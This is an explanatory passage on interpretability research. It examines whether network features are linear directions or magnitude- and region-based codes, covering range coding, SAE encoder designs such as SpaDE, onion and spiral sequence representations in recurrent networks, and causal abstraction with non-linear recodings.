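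### Neurons or other directions

Finding that concepts occupy separate ranges of a neuron's activation would not show that the network stores them in ranges, because the neuron's axis may be the wrong direction to measure. For example, the earlier directions for "cat" and "happy" were (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). If the two concepts usually occur separately, each at a strength of about 5, the first coordinate is near 5 for "cat" and near 3 for "happy". The method of Haider and colleagues would assign them two ranges of one neuron, even though each concept has its own direction and the earlier linear probe for "cat" still gives about 5 for "cat" and 0 for "happy".

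The bell-shaped distributions do not show that neurons are special either. A weighted sum of many small contributions tends to be roughly normal, so most directions would probably have similar distributions, with different means for different topics. The random rotation suggested earlier for extreme values would be a useful control here too. If ranges on the rotated axes work as well as ranges on neurons, the effect does not depend on neurons.

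Haider and colleagues repeated the experiment with learned directions, using published SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. Deleting SAE features only when their activations fell within a concept's range again erased the target concept about as well as always deleting them, with less damage to other concepts and a smaller rise in perplexity. This suggests neurons are not essential to the effect, but the comparison lacks the same control. Two topics could also share a general feature, such as one for proper names, at different average strengths. Their ranges would then differ even though the feature had only one meaning.

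They also compared their method with removing a single direction, the difference between the average activations for the target concept and for the others. In Llama, this destroyed all the concepts and greatly raised perplexity, which may be due to how they computed the direction. If they averaged over all tokens, as their default steering method does, the averages included the first token, which often has massive activations. These affect the average less in longer texts, so a difference in text length between topics could make the difference vector point partly along the dominant direction, and removing it would then damage everything. Repeating the test without the first token would check this.

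### What SAE encoders can isolate

An SAE may miss range-coded features because its encoder limits the shape of the region where a feature can be active. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) calls this region the feature's receptive field and derives its shape for common SAE designs.

In the classic ReLU design and in JumpReLU, a feature is active across a *half-space*, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose one concept occupies the band between 2 and 4 on an axis, with other concepts on either side. Along that axis, the encoder computes ax + b, which only rises or only falls as x increases. A feature that is active at 3 is therefore also active at every higher value or at every lower one, so it can't isolate the band.

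Two features can do it together. In a JumpReLU SAE, two features that measure the same direction with thresholds of 2 and 4 give:

| Value on the axis | Feature with threshold 2 | Feature with threshold 4 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The difference is nonzero only in the band. Someone who labels the features one at a time would miss this, because the first feature would appear to respond to two unrelated concepts and the second to only one of them.

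A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest feature values, so which features are active depends mainly on the activation vector's direction. If the encoder has no constant terms, doubling the vector doubles every feature's value and leaves the same k features active. The encoder then can't use different features for strengths 1, 3 and 5, which all lie on one ray from the origin. Constant terms can remove this limit. Suppose only one feature can be active, and three features compute 2, x and 2x − 4, where x is the strength. The first is largest below 2, the second between 2 and 4, and the third above 4. A TopK SAE could therefore isolate the middle band in principle, but training may not find this solution.

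### An encoder based on distance

Hindupur and colleagues designed an SAE called SpaDE that makes such regions easier to learn. Each feature i has a prototype wᵢ, which is a point in activation space instead of a direction. The encoder computes

f = sparsemax(−λ‖x − w₁‖², −λ‖x − w₂‖², …)

where λ controls how sharply the features compete. Sparsemax finds the closest list of strengths that are all non-negative and add up to 1, and it often sets most of them to exactly zero.

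With prototypes at 1, 3 and 5 on an axis and λ = 1, the middle feature is active between 1.75 and 4.25 and is the only active feature between 2.25 and 3.75. A larger λ moves these limits closer to 2 and 4. One feature can now represent the band, but its strength now measures how close the vector is to one prototype compared with the others, instead of how far the vector extends in some direction.

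Hindupur and colleagues first tested the encoders on artificial clusters of points in two dimensions. The clusters had different norms, and no straight line could separate those with smaller norms from all the others. The ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs had features with a perfect F1 score of 1 for a separable cluster, but none above 0.5 for an inseparable one. TopK had moderate scores on both, and SpaDE reached 1 on both.

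SpaDE also did best on real activations. In small transformers trained on an artificial grammar, its best features identified parts of speech perfectly, but those of ReLU and JumpReLU did not. In the image model DINOv2, its best features matched the ten image classes more closely than those of the other designs, and matched four classes perfectly.

These results show that the choice of encoder affects which concepts an SAE finds, but they are weak evidence that real networks store concepts in bands. Hindupur and colleagues built the inseparable clusters into the artificial data. For the real activations, they interpret low ReLU and JumpReLU scores as a sign that some classes are hard to separate linearly. But an SAE is trained to reconstruct activation vectors without class labels, so it can miss a class that a linear probe would separate easily. Training a linear probe for each class would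 show which classes are linearly separable.

The tests also favoured SpaDE by using examples that each belonged to exactly one class, which suits features that share a fixed total strength. Hindupur and colleagues note that overlapping concepts may behave differently. They also warn that SpaDE can split one concept into several narrow features, as it did with one of the artificial clusters.

### Two thresholds or one region

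A defender of directions could reply that a band needs no new kind of unit, since two thresholds on one direction describe it completely. The strength of this reply depends on whether each threshold has its own meaning. In the bracket circuit, the lower threshold could mean "inside a list" and the upper one "inside a nested list". The middle band would then mean "inside a list that is not nested", which combines two sensible features that both follow from one graded property.

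If the band from 2 to 4 means sport and everything above 4 means business, passing the lower threshold means only "sport or business". Nobody would choose that as a feature except to construct the band. The direction and strength still locate the activation vector exactly, but identifying what it represents requires a separate list of ranges and their meanings. The reply therefore amounts to accepting that the regions are the units, which is where the region-based decompositions discussed later start. It also makes the account hard to refute, because enough thresholds on a single direction could describe almost any code.

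The two accounts also predict different results when an investigator steers the feature. If strength grades one property, raising it from 1 to 3 to 5 should keep making that property more likely in the output, at least until the model breaks down. If sport occupies a band, its probability should rise between 1 and 3, then fall between 3 and 5 as business becomes more likely. The investigator would also need to rule out another direction that separates the two topics, as one did for "cat" and "happy", and check that the same change along random directions does not produce the same rise and fall. None of the experiments on ranges has yet shown this pattern in a language model.

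A positive result would apply only to the layer where the investigator found it, because the next MLP could turn the region that represents sport into an ordinary direction. Two neurons could each apply one of the two thresholds, and their output weights could subtract one result from the other and write the difference along a new direction.

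## Testing for sequences stored at different scales

A network could also use scale to record order. Csordás and colleagues report "onion representations" in small recurrent networks. In these representations, a token has the same direction at every position and only its scale changes. The network recalls the sequence by removing one token at a time from the representation.

### A toy model

To illustrate the idea, they built a toy model that adds the first token's vector to its memory at full size, the second at 0.4 of full size, the third at 0.4² = 0.16, and so on. It stores the sequence a, b, a as

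a + 0.4b + 0.16a = 1.16a + 0.4b

To recall the sequence, the model repeatedly outputs the strongest token and subtracts it at the scale for that position:

1. The strongest token is a. Subtracting 1a leaves 0.16a + 0.4b.
2. The strongest token is now b. Subtracting 0.4b leaves 0.16a.
3. The only token left is a.

The subtraction depends on the model receiving each token it outputs as its next input. The model then adds that token's vector to its memory with a negative sign.

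The procedure works only if each token outweighs everything stored after it. In the worst case all the later tokens are the same, so their scales add up. For a factor γ and a first token at scale 1, they total at most

γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ)

For sequences of any length, this stays below 1 only if γ is less than 0.5. With γ = 0.4, the total never exceeds 0.67. With γ = 0.6, the sequence a, b, b, b becomes a + 1.18b, and the model wrongly outputs b first. The memory still determines the sequence, since no other sequence of four tokens gives those strengths, but picking the strongest token no longer recovers it. This calculation assumes that the token vectors are perpendicular and equally long. If they overlap, γ may have to be smaller.

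### Relative scale and the norm

Doubling the memory gives 2.32a + 0.8b. The norm has doubled, but a is still 2.9 times as strong as b. Scaling by any other positive factor also preserves this ratio, so the order of the strengths does not depend on the norm.

If the length of the sequence is known, the ratios are enough to recover the whole sequence. For three tokens, the strengths add up to 1 + 0.4 + 0.16 = 1.56. The doubled strengths add up to 3.12, so halving them restores 1.16 and 0.4. The norm adds information only when the length is unknown and the sequence repeats a single token. For example, the model stores "a" as the vector a and "a, a" as 1.4a, which have the same direction.

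Doubling the memory from a + 0.4b to 2a + 0.8b would still disrupt recall, because the model subtracts fixed amounts. After the first output, 1.32a + 0.8b would remain, and the model would output a again instead of b. An experiment that only rescales the whole vector could therefore wrongly suggest that the norm encodes order, when the ratios between the tokens' scales do. A better test would swap the scales of two tokens. Changing a + 0.4b to 0.4a + b should reverse the output from a, b to b, a.

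### Gated recurrent units and the repeat task

The main experiments use *gated recurrent units* (GRUs), a type of recurrent network that carries one activation vector, its hidden state, from each step to the next. At step t it computes

h_t = (1 − z_t) ⊙ h_{t−1} + z_t ⊙ u_t

Here u_t is a candidate update that the network computes from the current token and the previous state. The *gate* z_t contains a number between 0 and 1 for each coordinate. A coordinate whose gate is 0 keeps its old value, and one whose gate is 1 takes the new value.

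A gate that closes gradually can produce an onion representation. If all coordinates have gates of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.05 for three successive tokens, and each candidate update depends only on its own token, the tokens end up at scales of about 0.61, 0.19 and 0.05.

Csordás and colleagues trained GRUs to repeat random sequences of up to nine tokens from a set of 30 symbols. The network reads the whole sequence, receives a start signal, and then outputs the tokens in order. The hidden state after the last token is its only record of the sequence. During recall, the network receives its own previous output as input, as the toy model does. They trained networks with hidden states of 48 to 1,024 dimensions on a million sequences, with five training runs for each size. Networks of the two smallest sizes repeated 95 and 97 per cent of new sequences without an error, and the larger ones repeated all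 of them.

### Three hypotheses

The most direct linear code would give each position its own group of dimensions, possibly after a rotation of the whole space. Csordás and colleagues tested for this by copying parts of the hidden state from one sequence to another. For example, replacing the subspaces for positions one and three in the state for "x d y c" with those from "b q a r" should make the network output "b d a c" if each position has its own subspace. To learn the rotation and which dimensions belong to each position, they used distributed alignment search, which leaves the network itself unchanged.

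A network might store each pair of neighbouring tokens in its own subspace, such as "b d", "d a" and "a c" for the sequence "b d a c". This would be useful to a network that receives its last output as input, because it could use that token to look up the next one. It would need more than that token if the token occurs twice in the sequence. Each token in the middle of a sequence belongs to two pairs, so the test replaces two subspaces to change it.

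**A scale for each position.** This hypothesis predicts that one can change the token at position j by subtracting the old token's vector and adding the new one at that position's scale:

h′ = h + s_j ⊙ (x_new − x_old)

s_j = gγ^j + βj + b

The intervention learns a vector x for each token and the numbers g, γ, β and b for each coordinate. The exponential term γ^j provides the shrinking scale.

The table gives the percentage of interventions after which the network produced the intended sequence.

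| Hidden size | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace for each position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Subspace for each pair | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Scale for each position | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

The largest networks store each position in its own subspace, and the network with 256 dimensions mostly stores pairs. In the two smallest networks, only the scale intervention works. The first test is harder than the other two because it can replace several tokens at once. But the pair test and the scale intervention both change one token at a time, so their results of 1 per cent and 87 per cent can be compared directly.

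The networks also differ in how their gates close. With 1,024 dimensions, the gates for individual coordinates close sharply at different positions, so each group of coordinates keeps a different token, whereas with 64 dimensions all the gates close gradually and together. Csordás and colleagues noticed this pattern after the first two hypotheses had failed, which led them to the third.

As a control, they fixed both γ and β at 1, so the scale could change only by one unit per position. Its magnitude could still fall in equal steps, for instance from 9 to 1 if g + b is −10, but it could not shrink by a constant factor. Accuracy fell to 21 per cent, which suggests that the shape of the decline matters, not just the fact that later tokens are smaller.

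### Recall without feedback

If the code requires peeling, a decoder without feedback should have difficulty reading it. Csordás and colleagues trained several probes to recover the sequence from the hidden state. They then trained a second set of GRUs that received only blank inputs during recall, and repeated the probes and interventions on those. The table gives the accuracy in per cent for networks with 64 dimensions.

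| Test | Network trained with feedback | Network trained without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 1 | 89 |
| MLP probe | 4 | 95 |
| GRU probe without feedback | 25 | 98 |
| GRU probe with feedback | 98 | 100 |
| Onion probe | 97 | 96 |
| Intervention: subspace for each position | 0 | 37 |
| Intervention: subspace for each pair | 1 | 95 |
| Intervention: scale for each position | 87 | 41 |

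The onion probe uses a small MLP to identify the strongest token, subtracts that token at a learned scale, and repeats. The MLP begins with a LayerNorm, which Csordás and colleagues say greatly speeds up training. The speedup makes sense for a relative code, because each removal shortens the vector and normalisation restores its size.

The right-hand column is the best evidence in the study. There, the search for subspaces succeeds in a state with only 64 dimensions, so its failure in the left-hand column is unlikely to be a weakness of the method. The two networks have the same size and task, and differ only in whether they receive feedback. The network without feedback learned a mostly linear code based on pairs, while the network with feedback learned one that linear probes can't read.

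The GRU probe without feedback recovered 25 per cent of the sequences, so the results do not support the conclusion by Csordás and colleagues that a decoder without feedback cannot read an onion representation at all. In principle, such a probe could identify the strongest token and subtract it internally, and its failures may only show that this is hard to learn.

A linear probe should also be able to read the first token of an ideal onion representation, because that token is always the strongest. The probe's accuracy should then fall at later positions. Testing this prediction requires reporting accuracy for each position rather than a single score for the whole sequence.

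### Why the scale intervention works on large networks

The scale intervention succeeds 94 per cent of the time in the largest network, even though it stores each position in its own subspace. A high score therefore does not show that a network uses an onion representation.

Csordás and colleagues suggest that this happens because the gates of every network start open and then close in order. The intervention learns a different rate of decline for each coordinate, so a mixture of fast and slow declines can approximate gates that close at different times.

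The formula is flexible enough to fit some purely linear codes. Suppose a network stores the first token in coordinate one and the second in coordinate two. The correct scales are then (1, 0) for position one and (0, 1) for position two. Setting the exponential term to zero and using 2 − j for the first coordinate and j − 1 for the second gives exactly these values. With nine positions the fit would usually be only approximate, but it could still be good enough for the network to output the right token.

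The formula also allows a token's direction to change between positions. If a token's vector is (1, 1) and its two coordinates are multiplied by 0.4 and 0.8 at each position, it becomes (0.4, 0.8) one position later, a turn of about 18 degrees. The toy model, by contrast, multiplies the whole vector by one number.

The evidence for onion representations in the small networks therefore comes from four results together: the scale intervention works, both subspace interventions fail, linear probes fail, and the gates close in sync. A stricter intervention would use a single number per position for all coordinates. It should still work on a true onion representation but fail on a network that gives each position its own subspace.

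### Capacity

Csordás and colleagues explain the onion representation as a way of saving space. A linear code needs a separate direction for each combination of token and position. They count 300 of these in a 64-dimensional space, but 30 tokens and nine positions give 270; 300 would require ten positions. An onion representation needs only 30 directions, which could all be perpendicular even in 48 dimensions.

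However, a linear code does not need 270 perpendicular directions, because only one token can occupy each position. Each of the nine positions could have its own seven of the 64 dimensions, and seven dimensions have room for at least 126 directions that are 60 degrees or more apart. The networks trained without feedback solved the task with a mostly linear code, so 64 dimensions are enough, and lack of space cannot be the whole explanation at that size. Feedback seems to make an onion representation easy to use, and a small state may make that representation easier to learn than the alternatives. Space may matter more with 48 dimensions, where the network without feedback did not solve the task well.

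The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) uses a similar count for recurrent networks that must recall each input after a fixed delay. A network that keeps d features until delay τ has to represent d(τ + 1) combinations of feature and age. The survey draws on experiments by Sharma, Proca and colleagues in *Temporal Superposition and Feature Geometry of RNNs Under Memory Demands* (2026). Their networks with two-dimensional states kept five features with no delay, three at a delay of one step, two at a delay of two, and one at longer delays. At the first three delays, the networks therefore held five or six combinations in two dimensions, which again shows that combinations can outnumber dimensions. However, inputs were rare in that task, whereas the repeat task fills every position.

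### Numerical precision

An onion representation uses fewer directions but requires more precision. When each token's scale is 0.4 times the previous token's, the ninth token has a scale of 0.4⁸, or about 0.00066. If the first token has put a value of 1 in some coordinate, the network has to distinguish 1 from 1.00066.

The 16-bit format bf16, which is common in machine learning, cannot do this. Just above 1, its neighbouring values are about 0.0078 apart, so 1.00066 rounds to 1 and the ninth token is lost from that coordinate. The eighth token, at 0.0016, is lost too. The other common 16-bit format, half precision, has steps of about 0.00098 there, so 1.00066 rounds to 1.00098 and the ninth token remains at about one and a half times its proper scale.

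Each further token needs about 1.3 more bits, because log₂(1/0.4) ≈ 1.3. A single coordinate of this kind can therefore hold about six or seven tokens in bf16, which has eight significant bits, and about 18 in the standard 32-bit format, which has 24.

Yet Csordás and colleagues report that their networks learned onion representations easily in bf16. They suggest that the networks combine many redundant coordinates, which is plausible for two reasons. First, floating-point steps are smaller near zero, so a coordinate where the first token contributes only 0.01 has steps of about 0.00006, small enough to record the ninth token's contribution of 0.00066. Second, even where the step is 0.0078, that contribution is about 8 per cent of a step. If the values in 64 such coordinates lie at random points between steps, it would alter the rounded value in about five of them. The factor of 0.4 also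 comes from the toy model, and the trained networks may use different factors.

Errors in peeling may limit the sequence length more than rounding does. If the network subtracts the first token at a scale of 0.99 instead of 1, a remainder of 0.01 stays in the memory, which is as strong as the sixth token and 15 times stronger than the ninth. Csordás and colleagues did not measure how many tokens an onion representation can hold.

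### Where else such a code could occur

Csordás and colleagues note that onion representations suit recalling a sequence in order or in reverse, but not general storage. A network can read the fourth token only after removing the three stronger ones. A task that requires recalling the fourth token directly would favour a code that makes each position separately accessible. They found onion representations only in small GRUs on one artificial task, and did not test transformers or *state space models*, a newer family of recurrent networks that includes Mamba.

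They think similar codes could still appear in large language models, which represent a very large number of features in a comparatively small residual stream. Normalisation would not prevent this, since it preserves the relative strengths within a vector. But a transformer can attend to earlier tokens, so it has less need to compress a sequence into one vector. State space models have to carry the past in a fixed-size state, so they are a more promising place to look for such codes.

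As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published an independent replication of the GRU experiments or shown an onion representation in a transformer or state space model.

### A network that repeats English words

Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026) reported the closest later test in *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*. They studied a single LSTM, another kind of gated recurrent network, that an earlier project had trained to repeat the 30,000 most frequent English words, sound by sound. They analysed its two state vectors, each with 128 dimensions, together.

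They first measured how much the state changes when the network reads each sound. The norm of the change was largest for the first sound and smaller for later ones, as expected in an onion representation. Three untrained networks of the same design did not show this decline, so the trained network must have learned it. But the changes for the same sound had similar directions only at neighbouring positions and were almost perpendicular at distant ones, whereas in a pure onion representation they would all be parallel.

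Momeni and colleagues therefore proposed a "spiral" code, in which the scale shrinks and the direction turns steadily with position. They tested it by replacing one sound in the stored word and checking whether the network produced the intended result. The table gives the accuracy in per cent.

| Intervention | Real word changed to invented word | Invented word changed to real word |
|---|---|---|
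| Subspace for each position | 0 | 10 |
| Subspace for each pair | 17 | 23 |
| Onion | 63 | 90 |
| Spiral | 72 | 93 |

The spiral's advantage was largest from the fourth sound onwards, where a shrinking scale alone hardly separates the positions. The spiral also has fewer learned parameters than the onion formula, so extra parameters don't explain its advantage.

Their comparison of other formulas includes something close to the stricter test suggested above. In one version, a single number per position multiplies a fixed vector, so the edit for a given pair of sounds always lies along the same line. These are the results for changing real words to invented ones:

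| How the edit may vary with position | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Size only, along a fixed line | 63.5% |
| Onion formula | 65.0% |
| Straight-line change in each coordinate | 65.8% |
| Spiral | 72.9% |
| Any mixture of eight learned patterns | 78.0% |

An edit that varies only in size achieves about four-fifths of the accuracy of the most flexible version, and letting the direction vary accounts for the rest. The onion formula does no better than a straight-line change, so these results don't show that the scale shrinks exponentially. None of the formulas kept the scale constant across positions, so it is unclear how much of the 63.5 per cent depends on position.

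The spiral may also be a partial move towards separate subspaces. The formula rotates the vector of scales and then multiplies it, entry by entry, by the difference between the two sounds. Rotating the scales (1, 0) by 90 degrees gives (0, 1), so the first coordinate stores one sound and the second stores the next. A spiral with large turns can therefore be a linear code, while one with no turns is an onion representation. This could fit the effect of size in the GRUs, where subspaces replaced the scale code as the hidden state grew. Momeni and colleagues suggest testing whether the angle between positions grows with the size of the network.

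Accuracy also depended on whether the new word was plausible in English. Excluding words with three-sound combinations that never occurred in training raised the spiral's score from 72 to 87 per cent. When both the original and the new word were real, the onion and spiral interventions each exceeded 99 per cent, and the subspace interventions reached 57 and 70 per cent. The decoder may be more likely to output familiar words, which would compensate for an imperfect edit. The repeat task avoids this problem because its sequences are random.

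Momeni and colleagues also analysed recordings from 59 electrodes in the auditory cortex of nine people listening to sentences. The change in response from one sound to the next was smaller later in a word. They acknowledge that this correlation does not show whether the brain uses the size of the response to identify a sound's position.

### Fading memories and role vectors

A decline in scale can also result from forgetting. Sharma and colleagues trained small networks to reproduce each input after a fixed delay. When the networks were fully linear, each step rotated the older inputs and shrank them towards zero. A fixed linear readout then recovered the input of the right age, without any peeling. The shrinking mainly removed inputs that the network no longer needed. Declining norms across successive contributions are therefore not enough to establish an onion representation. The investigator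 also has to show that changing a token's scale changes its place in the output.

A *tensor product representation* is a broader way to describe how networks store sequences, and it covers both linear codes and onion representations. Each token has a vector, and each position has a role vector. The network multiplies every entry of the token's vector by every entry of its position's role vector, then adds up the results for all positions. If the role vectors for two positions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the network stores their tokens in separate subspaces. If they are (1, 0) and (0.4, 0), the tokens share the same directions at different scales, as in the toy model. Momeni and colleagues point out that the onion and spiral codes are compressed versions of this scheme.

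*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) reports that such equations closely approximate the states of many networks, including GRUs that reverse lists. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) tested simple recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs that copy or reverse sequences of six tokens from a vocabulary of 20. When they replaced each network's state with the output of a fitted equation, the network still produced the correct sequence 99.97 per cent of the time.

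The equation can express both a linear code and an onion representation, so this success does not distinguish between them. The linear probes are more informative, because a linear map can recover every token exactly only if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Zhang and McCoy's probes were nearly perfect for the simple recurrent networks but less accurate at some positions in the GRUs and LSTMs. Those networks had 256 dimensions and a shorter sequence to store than in the repeat task, so we would expect them to have enough room for a mostly linear code.

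As a direct test, an investigator could also use the fitted equation to compare the vectors that the network adds for the same token at different positions. If the vectors are parallel but differ in length, the network uses an onion representation. If they are nearly perpendicular, it stores the positions separately.

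## Deciding whether directions are still enough

Suppose an investigator has run these tests and found a magnitude that carries information and affects the output. The onion representation is the clearest example so far. In the toy model, a + 0.4b stores the sequence a, b, and 0.4a + b stores b, a. Both memories contain the same two directions, so a strict direction-only account cannot distinguish them. The investigator can respond in four ways:

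- Keep directions with strengths, as in the definition by Elhage and colleagues, which Olah later refined.
- Keep the directions, but describe separately how later computation reads them. The distinction that Garg and colleagues draw between linear storage and linear recovery leads to this.
- Allow any invertible recoding of the activations, and look for the network's variables among the recoded coordinates. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept this as a minimal definition of what a network computes, though not as a guarantee of a good explanation.
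- Replace directions with regions of activation space. Researchers at the company Conjecture suggested this in 2022 with their "polytope" view, and Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, developed a practical method that also uses regions.

Researchers on this question don't divide into rival camps. Atticus Geiger, for example, co-wrote the onion study and the papers on recodings and regions.

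### Olah's definition and the onion representation

In a 2024 note for Anthropic, Olah argues that the older definition mixed the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they behave linearly. Olah considers the second claim more important and splits it into two properties. "Composition as Addition" means that when several features are present, their vectors add up. "Intensity as Scaling" means that changing the length of a feature's vector changes the feature's intensity but not its meaning. Points on the same ray from the origin therefore mean the same thing to different degrees, and a change of meaning requires a change of direction. Olah also considers a third property, that a linear function can recover a feature's intensity with little noise, but is not sure it belongs in the definition.

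The definition allows features with more than one dimension, such as the circle of weekdays that Engels and colleagues describe in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024). The angle can represent the day, and the distance from the centre can represent its intensity. Olah expects most interpretability work to adapt easily to such features, but writes that researchers would have to start over if representations are not linear in the revised sense.

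The onion representation has the first property, because token vectors add up. It lacks the second, because 0.4a means that a comes second and does not mean a weaker a. With three positions, the strength of a can take eight values:

| Strength of a | Positions of a in the sequence |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 0.16 | Third |
| 0.40 | Second |
| 0.56 | Second and third |
| 1.00 | First |
| 1.16 | First and third |
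| 1.40 | First and second |
| 1.56 | All three |

The strength works like a binary number with one digit for each position. Raising it from 0.56 to 1.00 removes "a" from the second and third positions and puts it in the first, which doesn't make anything obvious more intense. Olah's July 2024 note doesn't discuss this kind of code because it came shortly before the onion study.

The best defense of the view that directions are enough is that strength measures urgency, meaning how soon the network should output a token. On this reading, a + 0.4b means that a is more urgent than b, and the onion representation is an ordinary graded code. This works if no token occurs twice, because sorting the tokens by strength then gives the sequence, but it fails when tokens repeat. The toy model stores a, b, a as 1.16a + 0.4b, where the extra 0.16 adds another a at the end. Since a already comes first without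 the extra 0.16, someone who read the strengths only as urgency would not know to output a twice.

The defender could instead treat "a in first position", "a in second position" and "a in third position" as three features, with the vectors a, 0.4a and 0.16a. As with the earlier two-digit code, the vectors still add up, but the features share one direction. Smith notes in *Aren't the MLPs in a transformer straightforward examples of this?* that one can always rescue the strong hypothesis by defining "feature" more vaguely. Smith would count a structure as strong counter-evidence if it clearly serves an algorithm but does not fit the original definition. The onion representation is such a structure, although so far it has been found only in small recurrent networks.

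### Smith's case against the strong form

Smith's main argument in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* is that finding many directions supports the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis but does not show that the rest of the network works the same way. Researchers may have found only the features that suit their tools. This argument does not depend on magnitude.

Smith also borrows a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A system represents something *explicitly* if some part of it stands for that thing, and *tacitly* if the system merely behaves in the right way. Suppose a chess program contains an explicit rule for how knights move. It still needs machinery to apply the rule. If that machinery relied on another explicit rule, the program would need further machinery to apply that one, so at some point there must be machinery that works without an explicit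 rule. A network might therefore move knights correctly without any direction for the rule.

A longer list of directions does not necessarily describe a network better. Smith imagines a network that represents three colours and three shapes with six directions. A large enough SAE might instead learn nine directions, one for each combination of colour and shape, and so hide the simpler structure.

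The argument gives a reason to doubt the strong form but does not refute it, because it shows that some knowledge must be tacit without showing how much. In the onion representation, for example, nothing in the memory a + 0.4b labels 0.4 as "second". The network's knowledge of what 0.4 means is in the weights that output the strongest token and subtract it. This favours keeping the directions and separately describing the weights that read them.

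### Regions instead of directions

The polytope view starts from networks whose neurons compute max(0, x), where x is a weighted sum of the neuron's inputs plus a constant. A flat boundary separates the inputs that turn a neuron on from those that leave it off. Together, these boundaries divide the input space into flat-sided regions called polytopes. Within each polytope, the whole network is a single linear map plus a constant.

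Length can matter in this view, because two vectors with the same direction can lie in different polytopes. For example, a neuron that computes max(0, x − 2) is off at x = 1 and on at x = 3. This depends on the constant −2. Without constants, every boundary passes through the origin, and scaling a vector never crosses one. In a transformer, normalisation also prevents a change in the residual stream's norm alone from moving the next MLP's input across a boundary, though a change in the relative strengths of features still can.

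There are far too many polytopes to interpret individually, since 100 neurons alone can have about 10³⁰ combinations of on and off. Shafran and colleagues instead learn a manageable number of regions from data. Their method describes an activation vector x as

x ≈ μ_k + W_k z

where μ_k is the centre of region k, the columns of W_k are a few local directions, and z says how far x lies from the centre along each of them. A probability model decides which region fits best. For example, suppose two equally common regions have centres at 1 and 3 on an axis and a standard deviation of 0.5. A value of 2.8 then belongs to the region around 3 with a probability of over 99 per cent, and its offset is −0.2.

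They trained such models on 100 million activation vectors each from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, with up to 32,000 regions and ten local directions per region. Some regions were narrow, such as one for the word "in" in different contexts. Others covered broad themes, such as films or emotions. To steer a model, they moved its activation vector towards a region's centre:

x′ = (1 − α)x + αμ_k

With α = 1, the result is the centre for any starting x. In most settings, this method steered better than SAE features, typically scoring about twice as high for coherence and relevance to the concept. On tests of locating causal variables, it beat a strong supervised baseline on five of eight tasks and was often competitive with distributed alignment search.

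The centres can differ in direction as well as magnitude, so these gains do not show that magnitude matters. A useful control would scale all activation vectors to the same magnitude before learning the regions. If the method then worked as well, it would not need differences in magnitude. The method also keeps part of the linear account, because it rebuilds each vector as a weighted sum of fixed vectors (the centres and local directions), although it calculates the weights non-linearly.

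Regions would suit a feature that occupies a band along one axis, but they describe an onion representation poorly. With 30 tokens and nine positions, there are 30⁹, or about 20 trillion, possible sequences, each stored at its own point. Thirty regions could identify the first token, but the other eight tokens would remain in the offset within the region, which would need its own smaller regions. Repeating this for each position is equivalent to peeling the onion one layer at a time.

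### Recoding the activations

Geiger and colleagues say that a network carries out a particular algorithm when one can recode its activations without losing information, group the recoded coordinates into the algorithm's variables, and show that changing those variables has the effects the algorithm predicts.

Their main example is a task with two pairs of objects, where the correct answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A natural algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. In an earlier study, Geiger and other colleagues looked for these intermediate results in a trained network. They found no groups of neurons that corresponded to them, but after rotating the layer, they found groups of coordinates that did.

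Recodings more flexible than a rotation can find variables that the network does not seem to compute. For example, a circuit might compute whether the first pair matches and then calculate the final answer directly from all four objects, without ever computing whether the second pair matches. One can still recover that fact from the circuit's two values, because the second pair matches exactly when the two values agree. Intervening on this recovered variable requires replacing parts of the circuit with new functions. Geiger and colleagues are still inclined to say that the circuit implements the algorithm, in a minimal sense.

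Under a stricter definition, part of a system represents a property if it carries information about that property, the system uses the information for the task, and the part can misrepresent the property. The scales in an onion representation plausibly meet all three criteria. They carry the order of the tokens, the network uses them for recall, and a memory with the wrong scales would make the network output the tokens in the wrong order.

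### When every algorithm fits every network

A peeling procedure could recode 1.16a + 0.4b as the tidy list a, b, a, which is what an investigator of the onion representation wants. The trouble is that unrestricted recodings can make almost anything look tidy. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that under five assumptions, some recoding aligns any algorithm for a task with any network that performs it:

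1. The set of possible inputs is countable, as the set of all finite texts is.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

The theorem depends mainly on its second and third assumptions. If every input has its own activation vector, a recoding can in effect identify the input from its vector, look up the value the algorithm would compute, and select a vector that leads to the output the algorithm requires. This works regardless of how the network itself computes its output. The interventions in the theorem only copy values that arise from actual inputs or from earlier interventions of the same kind, as in most experiments.

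Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained invertible neural networks as recodings to find out whether such recodings can be learned. They recoded the activations for one input, replaced some coordinates with those from another input, undid the recoding and let the original network continue. They then measured the percentage of cases in which the output matched the algorithm's prediction.

On the task with two pairs, rotations worked well in the early layers of a trained three-layer network but much less well in the last one. This seems to show where the network stores its intermediate results. The non-linear recodings scored nearly perfectly in every layer. Even an untrained network reached over 80 per cent on a task with only two possible answers.

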